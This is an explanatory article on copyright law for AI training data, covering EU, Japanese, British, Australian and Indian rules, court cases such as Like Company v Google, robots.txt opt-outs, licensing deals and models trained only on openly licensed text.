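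This question may come up in Canada. On October 6, 2026, Postmedia, Torstar, The Globe and Mail and The Canadian Press sued Anthropic in an Ontario court, according to The Canadian Press' own report, *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario* (2026). The publishers say Anthropic copied their articles to develop Claude, bypassed the technical measures on their websites and breached the sites' terms of service, and that it still copies articles to answer users' questions. According to PayAuthors' *Postmedia, Torstar, The Globe and Mail and The Canadian Press sue Anthropic* (2026), this is the first suit against Anthropic by news organizations, and the same publishers' 2024 suit against OpenAI is still pending.

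Anthropic had not commented by October 19, and the publishers have not proved their claims in court. In its EU summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says its crawler does not get around paywalls or passwords. But that crawler's data begins in March 2024, and Anthropic also trains on Common Crawl. If the publishers' articles reached Claude through a third party's copy, Anthropic could argue that it never bypassed a paywall, although it would still have copied the articles.

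## Copyright rules for AI training in Europe and other countries

The European Union has no general fair use defense. Its 2019 copyright directive instead has a specific exception for automated copying, called the text and data mining exception, and copyright owners can opt their works out of most of it. Without such an exception, copying protected works to train a model is generally unlawful in the EU, according to Verfassungsblog (2025), a German site on constitutional law.

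### The text and data mining exception

The directive defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique" for analyzing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 lets research organizations and cultural institutions such as libraries copy works to mine them for scientific research, and owners can't opt out. Article 4 lets anyone, including a company building a commercial chatbot, copy works for mining if they have lawful access to the works and the owners haven't reserved the right to mine them. A company may keep its copies only for as long as the mining requires.

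The EU's text and data mining exception covers only works to which the developer has lawful access. These include articles that anyone can open in a browser and journals that a company reads under a subscription, but not novels on LibGen. A developer that trained in Europe on pirated books would fall outside the exception even if no author had objected. American judges disagree about whether using a pirated source can make an otherwise fair use unfair.

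EU lawmakers adopted the directive three years before ChatGPT appeared, and people still dispute whether its exception for "mining" covers training a model that writes articles. A historian who counts words in old newspapers produces statistics, but a developer who trains a model on them produces something that may compete with the newspapers. The wording favors developers, because adjusting a model's weights extracts patterns from text. The AI Act also supports them, since its copyright rules refer to reservations under Article 4. The question is less settled politically. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, reports that the European Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen insists the exception covers AI training, while the European Parliament is exploring compulsory licensing. According to Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), the Munich court that ruled on song lyrics in ChatGPT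 accepted that the exception can cover building a model but not the lyrics a model memorizes.

### When an opt-out is valid

A copyright owner has to reserve the right expressly and "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for online material. "Machine-readable" could mean a standard signal such as a robots.txt file, or any text a machine can read, which now includes ordinary sentences.

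In the leading German case, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German nonprofit that built a public dataset of image links and captions that developers have used to train image generators. In 2021, LAION had downloaded one of his pictures from a stock agency's website to check that it matched its caption, although the agency's terms of use, written in ordinary English, barred automated programs. In September 2024, the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under the research exception, which rightsholders cannot opt out of. The judges did not have to decide whether the agency's terms counted as a machine-readable opt-out, but said they might well. They reasoned that AI can now understand ordinary language and that the AI Act expects developers to use "state-of-the-art technologies" to find opt-outs.

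A month later the Amsterdam District Court was stricter with the publisher DPG Media, which had sued a news monitoring service. DPG's robots.txt file blocked a few named AI crawlers, and the court did not accept that this reserved the publisher's rights against anyone else. Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code* describes the difference as one between a declaration addressed to people and a protocol addressed to machines.

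Hamburg's higher regional court narrowed that difference in December 2025. It dismissed Kneschke's appeal and held that the general exception also covered LAION's copying, because he had not shown that software could interpret the agency's terms in 2021. On this reasoning, an opt-out's validity depends on what technology could do when the developer copied the work. A written opt-out that was invalid in 2021 might be valid in 2026, when a cheap language model can read a website's terms.

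Developers can still object that the terms are usually on a separate page from the article, and that a ban on "automated programs" may be aimed at spam and not cover training. The court's view is not final, because it allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Until that court rules, a publisher is safer using a robots.txt rule that covers every crawler it wants to exclude than relying on a sentence in its terms.

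The directive also has no rule on whether a new opt-out applies to copies that a developer has already made lawfully. Old web crawls may still contain ten years of articles from a newspaper that opts out today. The developers of Apertus chose to apply opt-outs to older copies as well, but a company that reads the directive narrowly could decline to do so.

### The duty to have a copyright policy

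Since August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, the policy must cover how the developer identifies and respects rights holders' reservations against text and data mining. This duty also applies to developers that give their models away, and it is separate from the duty to publish a summary of training content.

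The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, describes what such a policy should contain. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise not to get around paywalls when they crawl, to exclude websites that courts or public authorities have identified as repeatedly infringing copyright, and to follow robots.txt. They also promise to reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works, and to give copyright owners a contact for complaints. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. Both still have the legal duty, but must show in some other way that they meet it.

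The AI Office can fine a developer that ignores reservations. The fine goes to the EU, so a publisher that wants compensation has to sue in a national court and show that the developer copied its articles. A Hungarian publisher's case against Google illustrates how hard that is.

### Like Company v. Google

Like Company runs several Hungarian web portals, including a free, ad-supported one about Lake Balaton. It sued Google in a regional court in Budapest, claiming that Google had used its articles to train Gemini's models and reproduced them in Gemini's answers between June 2023 and May 2024.

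The company relied on the press publishers' right, which Article 15 of the 2019 directive created. This right lets newspapers and news sites control how internet services use their publications online, except for links and very short extracts. The company confirmed at the hearing that it was not relying on copyright in the articles, according to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026).

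Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case* lists the four questions that the Budapest court sent to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Two concern whether training a model reproduces the publisher's articles and, if so, whether the text and data mining exception permits it. The other two concern whether a chatbot's answers can reproduce an article or make it available to the public. Inside Privacy's *CJEU receives questions on copyright rules applying to AI chatbot* reports Google's argument that the answers consisted largely of unprotected facts and were not identical copies. Google also argued that if the answers were reproductions, the data mining exception or another exception for temporary copies would cover them.

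At the hearing in March 2026, one of the judges asked whether Google accepted that a chatbot may memorize text whatever its purpose. Google's lawyer conceded that this can't be completely ruled out with statistical systems, but saw no evidence that the model had reproduced particular articles, Hong reported for Courthouse News.

On November 3, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his opinion. An Advocate General is an independent adviser who proposes a solution to the judges before they decide.

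#### Why he set the training questions aside

The Court of Justice of the European Union answers questions that a national court needs to resolve a real dispute, so Szpunar advised it to declare the two training questions inadmissible as hypothetical. According to the Court's press release *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), he said nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He also said training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use that the publishers' right covers.

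Any small publisher would face the same lack of evidence. Google's summary of its training content doesn't list the websites Google crawled, so Like Company could not have found its portals there. The "online use" objection would not apply to an author's copyright claim, because copyright covers reproduction in any form, but the author would still need the evidence.

Szpunar (2026) discussed training anyway in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, but warned that some of his views on these matters were provisional. He found that using protected works for training involves reproducing them. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) had argued in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, an article funded by Google, that training as such is not reproduction, because a model encodes statistical patterns and doesn't fix protected expression. They disagree partly about whether training includes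 building the dataset, which already holds a copy of each article.

He then concluded that the data mining exception generally permits these copies. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that the exception requires lawful access, so developers may not collect from obviously illegal sources such as shadow libraries. Publishers can also opt out.

Szpunar also checked the exception against the three-step test, an international rule that limits copyright exceptions to special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm its owner. He did not think the test required a narrower reading of the exception, although he accepted that a market for training licenses already exists and that free training would reduce the income from it. American publishers hope that such a market will defeat the fair use defense in New York. It matters less under the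 European rule, presumably because an owner who wants to sell licenses can first reserve the right.

#### When an answer can infringe

Szpunar advised the judges to focus on Gemini's answers. He said that fetching a news article to answer a question is an online use of the article, so the publishers' right can apply. The right protects how an article is written but not the news in it.

Under Rijo's test, a chatbot provider can infringe the right of reproduction by accessing an article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall. It can also infringe that right by giving an answer that reuses the article's form of expression so recognizably that the user no longer needs to read the original. If Gemini's answers systematically reuse articles' expression in this way, they also infringe the right to make the articles available to the public. Rijo says paraphrasing is not a complete defense.

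As under American copyright law, a publisher has no claim over an answer that reports only the facts, even if readers then skip the publisher's article. The hard cases will be long summaries that reword every sentence but keep the order and emphasis of the original.

The provider is responsible for infringing answers if they are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. Szpunar thought that Google seemed to have appropriate measures in place. He rejected Google's argument that a publisher who leaves articles open to everyone implicitly agrees to chatbots using them.

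Like Company's own example probably fails his test. In July 2023 its Lake Balaton site reported that a singer, Kozsó, wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. A user later asked Gemini to summarize the article. Gemini described a pool 25 meters long and 5 meters deep on the Tihany peninsula and mentioned critics who feared for the dolphins, but the article contained none of this. An answer of invented details can hardly copy the article's expression. The errors therefore made the answer worse for the reader but reduced Google's legal risk, at least under this right. A publisher whose name appears beside such an answer would need some other legal claim.

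The EU court adviser's opinion went against Google on the implied permission the company had claimed, but was favorable to it on training and on the only example before the court. Reuters' headline, *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026), reflects only the defeat.

#### Whether publishers can really refuse

Szpunar believed his reading would leave publishers in a "strong bargaining position", because chatbots need news articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel (2026) disputes this in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*. He counted 34 points in the opinion that make a claim about the market, 18 of which cite no source. The European Commission and competition authorities in France, Germany, Spain and Britain have examined bargaining between publishers and Google, but the opinion refers to none of them.

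His main objection starts from a fact in the opinion, that Google's crawlers collect pages for both search and chatbots. A publisher that blocks them may therefore become harder to find in search results. It would then lose many of its readers, while Google could answer from another newspaper's report of the same event. Threatening to block the crawlers gives the publisher little bargaining power if doing so would hurt it more than Google.

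Schrepel's objection is convincing for ordinary news, which many outlets cover, but weaker for a newspaper with exclusive reporting, which Google can't replace so easily. It is probably also weaker for the Gemini app than for the AI summaries in Google's search results, since Google-Extended lets publishers withhold pages from Gemini without blocking the search crawler.

On November 19, in a case about a Belgian law, Szpunar considered another way to help publishers. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) reports his view that a country may set up supervised negotiations between publishers and internet services and require the services to hand over the information needed to calculate a payment. But both sides must remain free not to sign, so such a procedure would do little for a publisher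 that Google can do without.

Neither opinion binds the judges, although the Court of Justice often follows its Advocates General. The judges began deliberating on *Like Company* after the November 3 opinion and had not ruled by early December. If they accept Szpunar's advice on admissibility, they may not formally decide how the exception applies to AI training, and his comments would be the best available guide.

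### Rules outside the EU

Other countries differ on whether a company needs permission to train on lawfully obtained works and whether it has to pay.

| Place | What a company may do | Can an owner refuse? | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Train without permission | Yes, with a valid reservation | Only by agreement |
| Japan | Train without permission, within limits | No general opt-out | Only by agreement |
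| United Kingdom | Needs permission for commercial training | Yes | By agreement |
| Australia | Needs permission in most cases | Yes | By agreement |
| India (proposal) | Train without permission | No | Compulsory royalty |

Since 2019, Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act has permitted copying when the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings that a work expresses. This covers training a model on thousands of novels to learn how sentences work. According to 2024 guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, it does not cover training on one illustrator's drawings so that the model will reproduce recognizable parts of them. The article also excludes copying that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, such as copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. It does not require lawful access to the works, though the agency discourages developers from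 knowingly collecting from pirate sites.

**United Kingdom.** British law permits copying for computational analysis only in non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed a wider exception with an opt-out, much like the EU's. More than 11,500 people and organizations responded. Of those who used the online form, 88 percent wanted licenses to be compulsory in every case and 3 percent supported the government's option. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures don't measure public opinion, but they show how strongly the creative industries objected. In its March 2026 report the government dropped its preference for the exception and put off changing the law. Companies therefore still need permission to train commercially in Britain.

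The Australian government ruled out a text and data mining exception in October 2025, but the debate has since reopened. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports growing opposition to an AI copyright proposal in Australia.

**India.** In December 2025 a committee appointed by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a compulsory license. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and copyright owners could not refuse. Developers would pay a share of their revenue to a central body, which would distribute it to the owners. Nasscom, India's technology industry association, dissented and asked for a data mining exception instead.

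A compulsory license avoids the cost of negotiating with millions of owners, which Szpunar also recognized as a reason to prefer a set tariff in some markets. The payments could be very small, however. Suppose the body collected $100 million a year for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and divided the money by length. A novel of 100,000 tokens would earn

$$\$100{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{100{,}000}{10{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \$1$$

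a year. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books pays about $3,100 per title. A different formula could favor books over web pages, but every increase for one group would come from the others' share.

### Training in one country and selling in another

Copyright is territorial, so each country's law governs copying done there. Suppose a German newspaper validly reserves its rights against text and data mining, and an American company copies its articles onto servers in Virginia, trains a model there and offers the chatbot in Germany. The reservation has no direct effect on the copying in Virginia, where the company can argue fair use. The newspaper would need to find a separate act of infringement in Germany.

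Offering a model in Germany could involve making a new copy of any newspaper article its weights contain. But a model has probably not memorized most newspaper articles, so a claim that offering it copies a particular article would usually fail under both the Munich ruling on song lyrics and the London ruling in Getty's case.

European courts can more easily apply EU copyright law to Gemini-style answers. Szpunar concluded that the publishers' right can cover them without breaching the territorial principle. Preiss (2026) reported for MLex that the EU's judges also asked at the March hearing whether Google's training abroad escapes EU copyright rules. Guadamuz (2026), in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, found one line of Szpunar's questions at the hearing "particularly problematic". As the title suggests, he worries that European courts might stop treating training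 and output as separate acts. Training that was lawful where it happened could then make a company liable wherever it sells the product.

Treating training and sale separately also has a drawback, because it lets a developer train in the country with the loosest rules and sell the model everywhere else. British authors, for example, gain little from a strict British rule if developers train abroad and the finished model doesn't count as a copy.

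The AI Act tries to deal with this by setting conditions for selling in the EU. Its preamble says that a developer selling a general-purpose model there should have a copyright policy regardless of where it did the copying, so that no company gains an advantage from weaker rules elsewhere. A preamble guides judges but does not create obligations on its own. A developer could also argue that the EU is in effect regulating copying in Virginia, though the AI Office can answer that it regulates only what companies sell in Europe. The German newspaper could complain to the office that the American company had ignored the newspaper's reservation, even if no German court would award damages for the training.

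## Licenses, opt-outs and openly licensed data

A publisher that wants to keep its articles out of AI training has to tell the companies that collect them. Whether a court would enforce the refusal depends on the country. Keeping the articles out also depends on whether the crawler's operator complies and who already has a copy.

### How a website refuses a crawler

Websites usually opt out with a robots.txt file. Each rule in it names a crawler and lists the parts of the site it should not visit. A newspaper that names GPTBot and disallows "/", meaning the whole site, has asked OpenAI not to collect any of its pages for training. The format dates from the mid-1990s. Search engines follow it partly because it keeps crawlers from overloading servers, but a program can ignore it.

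A site's terms of service can be more precise, for example by allowing academic use and forbidding commercial training, but most crawlers don't read them.

Network providers can enforce a website's refusal to be crawled. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, can block a crawler's request before it reaches the site, but only if it recognizes the crawler. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a payment protocol, describes an August 2025 report in which Cloudflare said Perplexity had used undeclared crawlers and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had disallowed its declared crawler. Perplexity disputed the report.

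Earlier research summarized in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that the major AI crawlers generally respect robots.txt, while AI bots as a whole comply only moderately. Some violations came from impostors using another crawler's name, so a visit from "GPTBot" in a server log is good evidence against OpenAI only if the network address belongs to OpenAI. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put test files on their own servers and found that compliance varied with the type of bot.

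*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) also found that large publishers that blocked AI crawlers got less traffic than they could otherwise have expected. Other crawlers besides Google's serve both search and AI. According to *terms.txt*, more than a third of the crawler requests that Cloudflare classified came from bots that collect pages for several purposes.

### How much text the refusals cover

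*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of these refusals. It covered 14,000 web domains behind three public training corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, and used the Internet Archive's old copies to track each site's robots.txt file and terms from 2016 to April 2024. It counted a domain's tokens as restricted if the domain completely blocked at least one of several AI developers or web archives.

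The restricted share of tokens in the three corpora rose from about 1 percent in mid-2023 to 5–7 percent by April 2024. For the largest domains, the share reached 20–33 percent. Nearly 45 percent of the tokens from large news sites were restricted, up from 3 percent a year earlier. The increase began just after OpenAI and Google announced the names that publishers could use to opt out of training.

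These figures count any site that blocked at least one organization, so they overstate what a single developer would lose. Among C4's largest domains, 25.9 percent of tokens came from sites that blocked OpenAI, 13.3 percent from sites that blocked Anthropic and 4.1 percent from sites that blocked Meta. Meta's share may be lower because publishers did not know its crawler's name, not because it behaved better. Terms of service restricted far more text, about 45 percent of C4, and often contradicted the same site's robots.txt file.

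Longpre and colleagues forecast that another 2 to 4 percent of all tokens would become restricted by April 2025. A later study suggests this was about right. It found 8 percent of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu off limits in January 2025, although it used a different corpus and list of crawlers.

Newer studies mostly count websites instead of tokens. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that a quarter of the thousand most-visited sites restricted AI crawlers, compared with a tenth of the top million. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that more than 35 percent of the top thousand block GPTBot, up from 5 percent in August 2023. Different site lists or dates may explain the difference between the two figures for the top thousand. A few sites now explicitly invite AI crawlers.

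### Copies that a refusal doesn't reach

A new rule in robots.txt affects only future visits. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, checks the file only when it fetches a page, so articles it copied earlier stay in the old releases.

In June 2026, Digital Content Next, a trade group whose members include the New York Times, Bloomberg and Fox, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter, though it has not filed a lawsuit. According to Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, the group wants Common Crawl to stop collecting its members' protected articles and to remove those already in the archive. In the letter, the group says Common Crawl sometimes told publishers it was complying with their requests, then said after long delays that the cost of solving technical problems had prevented it from doing so.

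Common Crawl had agreed to remove articles from The New York Times and from publishers represented by the Danish Rights Alliance, but The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that the articles were still available. Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, denied lying to publishers. He said the organization starts removal promptly and had never claimed the work was instant or complete. He also denied that its crawler, CCBot, goes behind paywalls.

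PPC Land reports that the News/Media Alliance, another trade group, sent a similar letter that pointed to Common Crawl's funding from AI companies. Common Crawl has received donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, though Tobitt names the founder's family foundation as its main funder. In *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), Skrenta describes Common Crawl's purpose as preserving the public web and giving everyone access to it. Both descriptions may be accurate, because historians, linguists and companies building chatbots can all use the archive for free.

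Even if a publisher's site were fully removed from Common Crawl, copies of its articles on other websites would remain. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) deleted from FineWeb-Edu every site that had opted out by January 2025. The share of documents that had a run of 50 tokens in common with a New York Times article fell from 0.354 percent to 0.267 percent. Many of the remaining matches came from republished articles. A robots.txt file applies only to its own website, so a newspaper can't use its file to protect articles that appear on other sites.

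### Stating terms and setting a price

A publisher can't use an ordinary robots.txt rule to ask for payment, or to let the same crawler collect pages for search but not for training. Cloudflare's Content Signals Policy adds a line to the file with separate preferences for search, AI input (using the page in an answer) and AI training.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, is working on a common vocabulary for such preferences. By March 2026, the group had removed many contentious terms and was making little progress between meetings, according to minutes from the IETF (2026). Keller and Thomson's August draft, *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026), states that its contents do not reflect a consensus. A companion draft on how to attach the preferences to web pages had expired by July, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page.

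Really Simple Licensing, which a group including Reddit, Yahoo and Medium launched in September 2025, lets a site link from robots.txt to a file of license terms. The terms can allow free use, require credit, or set a price for each crawl or for each answer that uses the page. A nonprofit collective is supposed to negotiate for many sites at once, as royalty societies do for songwriters. But a crawler that ignores the terms can still copy the page.

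In July 2025, Cloudflare began testing pay-per-crawl, which blocks crawlers that don't agree to pay. When a crawler requests a page, the server replies with a price and the rarely used HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required". If the crawler repeats the request and agrees to pay, it receives the page, and Cloudflare collects the money for the publisher.

Such payments might suit developers better than small publishers. At one cent a page, copying all 2.20 billion pages in Common Crawl's November 2026 release would cost

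$$2{,}200{,}000{,}000 \times \$0.01 = \$22 \text{ million},$$

a modest sum for a large AI company. The average site in that release has about 64 pages and would earn 64 cents. A higher price would help the site only if developers didn't decide to skip it.

### Who gets a licensing deal

Developers usually negotiate private contracts for large collections. OpenAI has signed with the Associated Press, Axel Springer, the Financial Times, News Corp, Condé Nast and the Guardian, among others. The parties rarely publish prices, so the table relies mostly on press reports from 2024 and 2025, including some by the Wall Street Journal and Reuters.

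| Deal | Reported price | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI (2024) | More than $250 million over five years | Display in answers and improving OpenAI's products |
| Reddit and Google (2024) | About $60 million a year | Training and Google's other products |
| HarperCollins and an AI company (2024) | $5,000 per book for three years | Training |
| New York Times and Amazon (2025) | $20 million to $25 million a year | Training, plus summaries and excerpts in Alexa |
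| Washington Post and OpenAI (2025) | Not public | Summaries, quotations and links in ChatGPT |

The right to display articles in answers can give a chatbot access to current reporting, while a license to train on an archive mostly supplies older text.

HarperCollins offered some nonfiction authors half of the $5,000, and they could refuse. Reddit's users wrote the posts that Google pays for but receive no share of the fee. Small websites are usually left out because negotiating a contract would cost more than their text is worth to a developer. Small developers, in turn, can't afford News Corp's price.

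### Whether refusals make chatbots less reliable

Reliable news publishers seem more likely to disallow AI crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 34.2 percent of news outlets disallowed GPTBot, but 55 percent of those with a record of highly factual reporting did. *Is Misinformation More Open?* compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites. Of the reputable sites, 60.0 percent disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites.

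If 100 reputable sites and 20 misinformation sites cover the same story, misinformation sites supply 17 percent of the pages. If each group blocks a crawler at those rates, 40 reputable and about 18 misinformation sites remain, and the misinformation share rises to about 31 percent. This is close to a worst case, because many sites that block one crawler allow others, and developers also get articles through licenses and republished copies.

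To measure the effect of opt-outs, Fan and colleagues trained two models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, one with the opted-out pages and one without. On ten tests of general knowledge and common sense, the model trained without those pages averaged 42.8 percent and the other 42.5. The small advantage came from one test, WinoGrande. When that test is excluded, the model trained without the pages averages 41.1 percent and the other 41.4, so the difference is probably noise. Also removing 1,158 news publishers, which supplied another 4 percent of the tokens, gave an average of 42.6 percent on all ten tests.

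The effect on specialized knowledge was larger. The researchers took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and continued training two versions, one with the opted-out medical pages and one without. The version with those pages scored 63.0 percent on questions about biomedical research, compared with 61.4 percent for the other, and 46.9 percent compared with 44.5 percent on a mixture of public health and science claims. The model trained without opted-out pages was also worse at handling facts from tables and lists and at resisting deliberately misleading questions.

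These results suggest that models still learn widely reported facts when some sites opt out, because other sites repeat them. Models are more likely to miss a detail that appears only in a few medical journals, which fits the evidence that they make more errors about facts that rarely appear in training. The experiment can't show how much opt-outs would harm a much larger model. It also didn't test web search, where blocking could matter more because a chatbot that can't open the best report on this morning's news has no older copies to rely on.

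### Models trained on permitted text

A developer that honors opt-outs can still train on copyrighted pages whose owners said nothing. A stricter approach is to use only text that is in the public domain or licensed for anyone to use, change and share. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including scientific papers, government documents, old books, software code and Wikipedia.

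They took particular care to avoid license laundering, in which someone reposts a copyrighted work under a license they had no right to grant. For web pages, a program searched 52 Common Crawl releases for Creative Commons licenses, but it also picked up pages where the license covered only a photograph. So the researchers checked the thousand largest domains by hand and kept only those whose entire content was openly licensed.

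A license doesn't make a source reliable. The collection's openly licensed news includes both Meduza, an independent Russian outlet, and Tasnim, an Iranian agency with ties to the Revolutionary Guards. News made up less than 0.04 percent of the training mix, while one set of scientific papers made up 27 percent.

The team trained two models with 7 billion weights, called Comma, and compared them with models of similar size trained on unlicensed text.

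| Model | Training tokens | Average on 11 tests | Average without the two coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma 1T | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 58.9 |
| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 59.9 |
| Comma 2T | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 60.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 69.1 |

Comma matches the two Llama models overall because it is much better at coding. It is weaker on everyday common sense, probably because few personal blogs and hobby sites have open licenses. Qwen3 scores higher, but it is a later model with at least 18 times as much training, so the gap can't be put down to licensing alone.

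The supply of text is a more serious limit. After filtering, the collection held about 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens, compared with more than 10 trillion for GPT-6 Astra. The researchers reached 2 trillion tokens by repeating the text, some sources as many as 16 times.

Apertus, the Swiss model, follows the less restrictive approach on a much larger scale. EPFL and its partners trained it on 15 trillion tokens. They collected the January 2025 robots.txt files of the largest domains and deleted opted-out sites from crawls going back to 2013, which removed about 8 percent of the English text and 4 percent of the rest. If a file was unavailable, they kept the site's pages, so a newspaper that had closed and gone offline could not opt out. They also left about 2 percent of tokens out of the loss calculation, which made it harder for the model to memorize whole passages.

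On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the 8-billion-weight version of Apertus scored 61.6 percent, close to the 63.4 percent of Meta's Llama 3.1 at the same size. The 70-billion-weight version scored only 65.2 percent, against Llama's 75.9. Opt-outs alone probably don't explain the larger gap, since both versions of Apertus honored the same ones. The developers suspect that the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, was too low for the larger version. Also, 40 percent of the training data was in languages other than English. Ai2's OLMo 2, which has 32 billion weights and focuses on English, scored 71.9 percent.

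The current version, Apertus 1.5, came out in July 2026. Its technical report, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), acknowledges that fully open models still trail those whose developers release the weights but not the data. An engineer at a company that works with Apertus estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch (Ibrahim, *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, 2026). One of the project's leaders says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) announcement that it isn't meant to compete with private companies' best models. The Swiss canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents.

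### Can developers do without unlicensed text?

OpenAI told a committee of Britain's House of Lords that training the leading models without copyrighted material would be "impossible". That is close to true, because copyright covers nearly everything people write, including most openly licensed text. But that doesn't mean developers must use the material without permission.

Comma, which a small team trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, matches the 2023 Llama models of the same size but is weak by the standards of December 2026. Experiments by Fan and colleagues suggest that honoring opt-outs lowers scores on general tests only slightly, but they used small models and opt-outs as of January 2025. Neither result shows that a model like Claude Fable 5.2 could reach its current abilities without training on unlicensed work.

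Large companies also have options that these research teams lacked. They can buy archives and books, pay people to write examples, and collect text from users who agree to share it. They could also train on text written by an older model, but if that model learned from unlicensed books, the new one would still depend on those books indirectly. Kandpal and colleagues excluded such text for this reason. A fair test would be to train a frontier-sized model only on purchased, openly licensed and public-domain text, and no company has published such a test.
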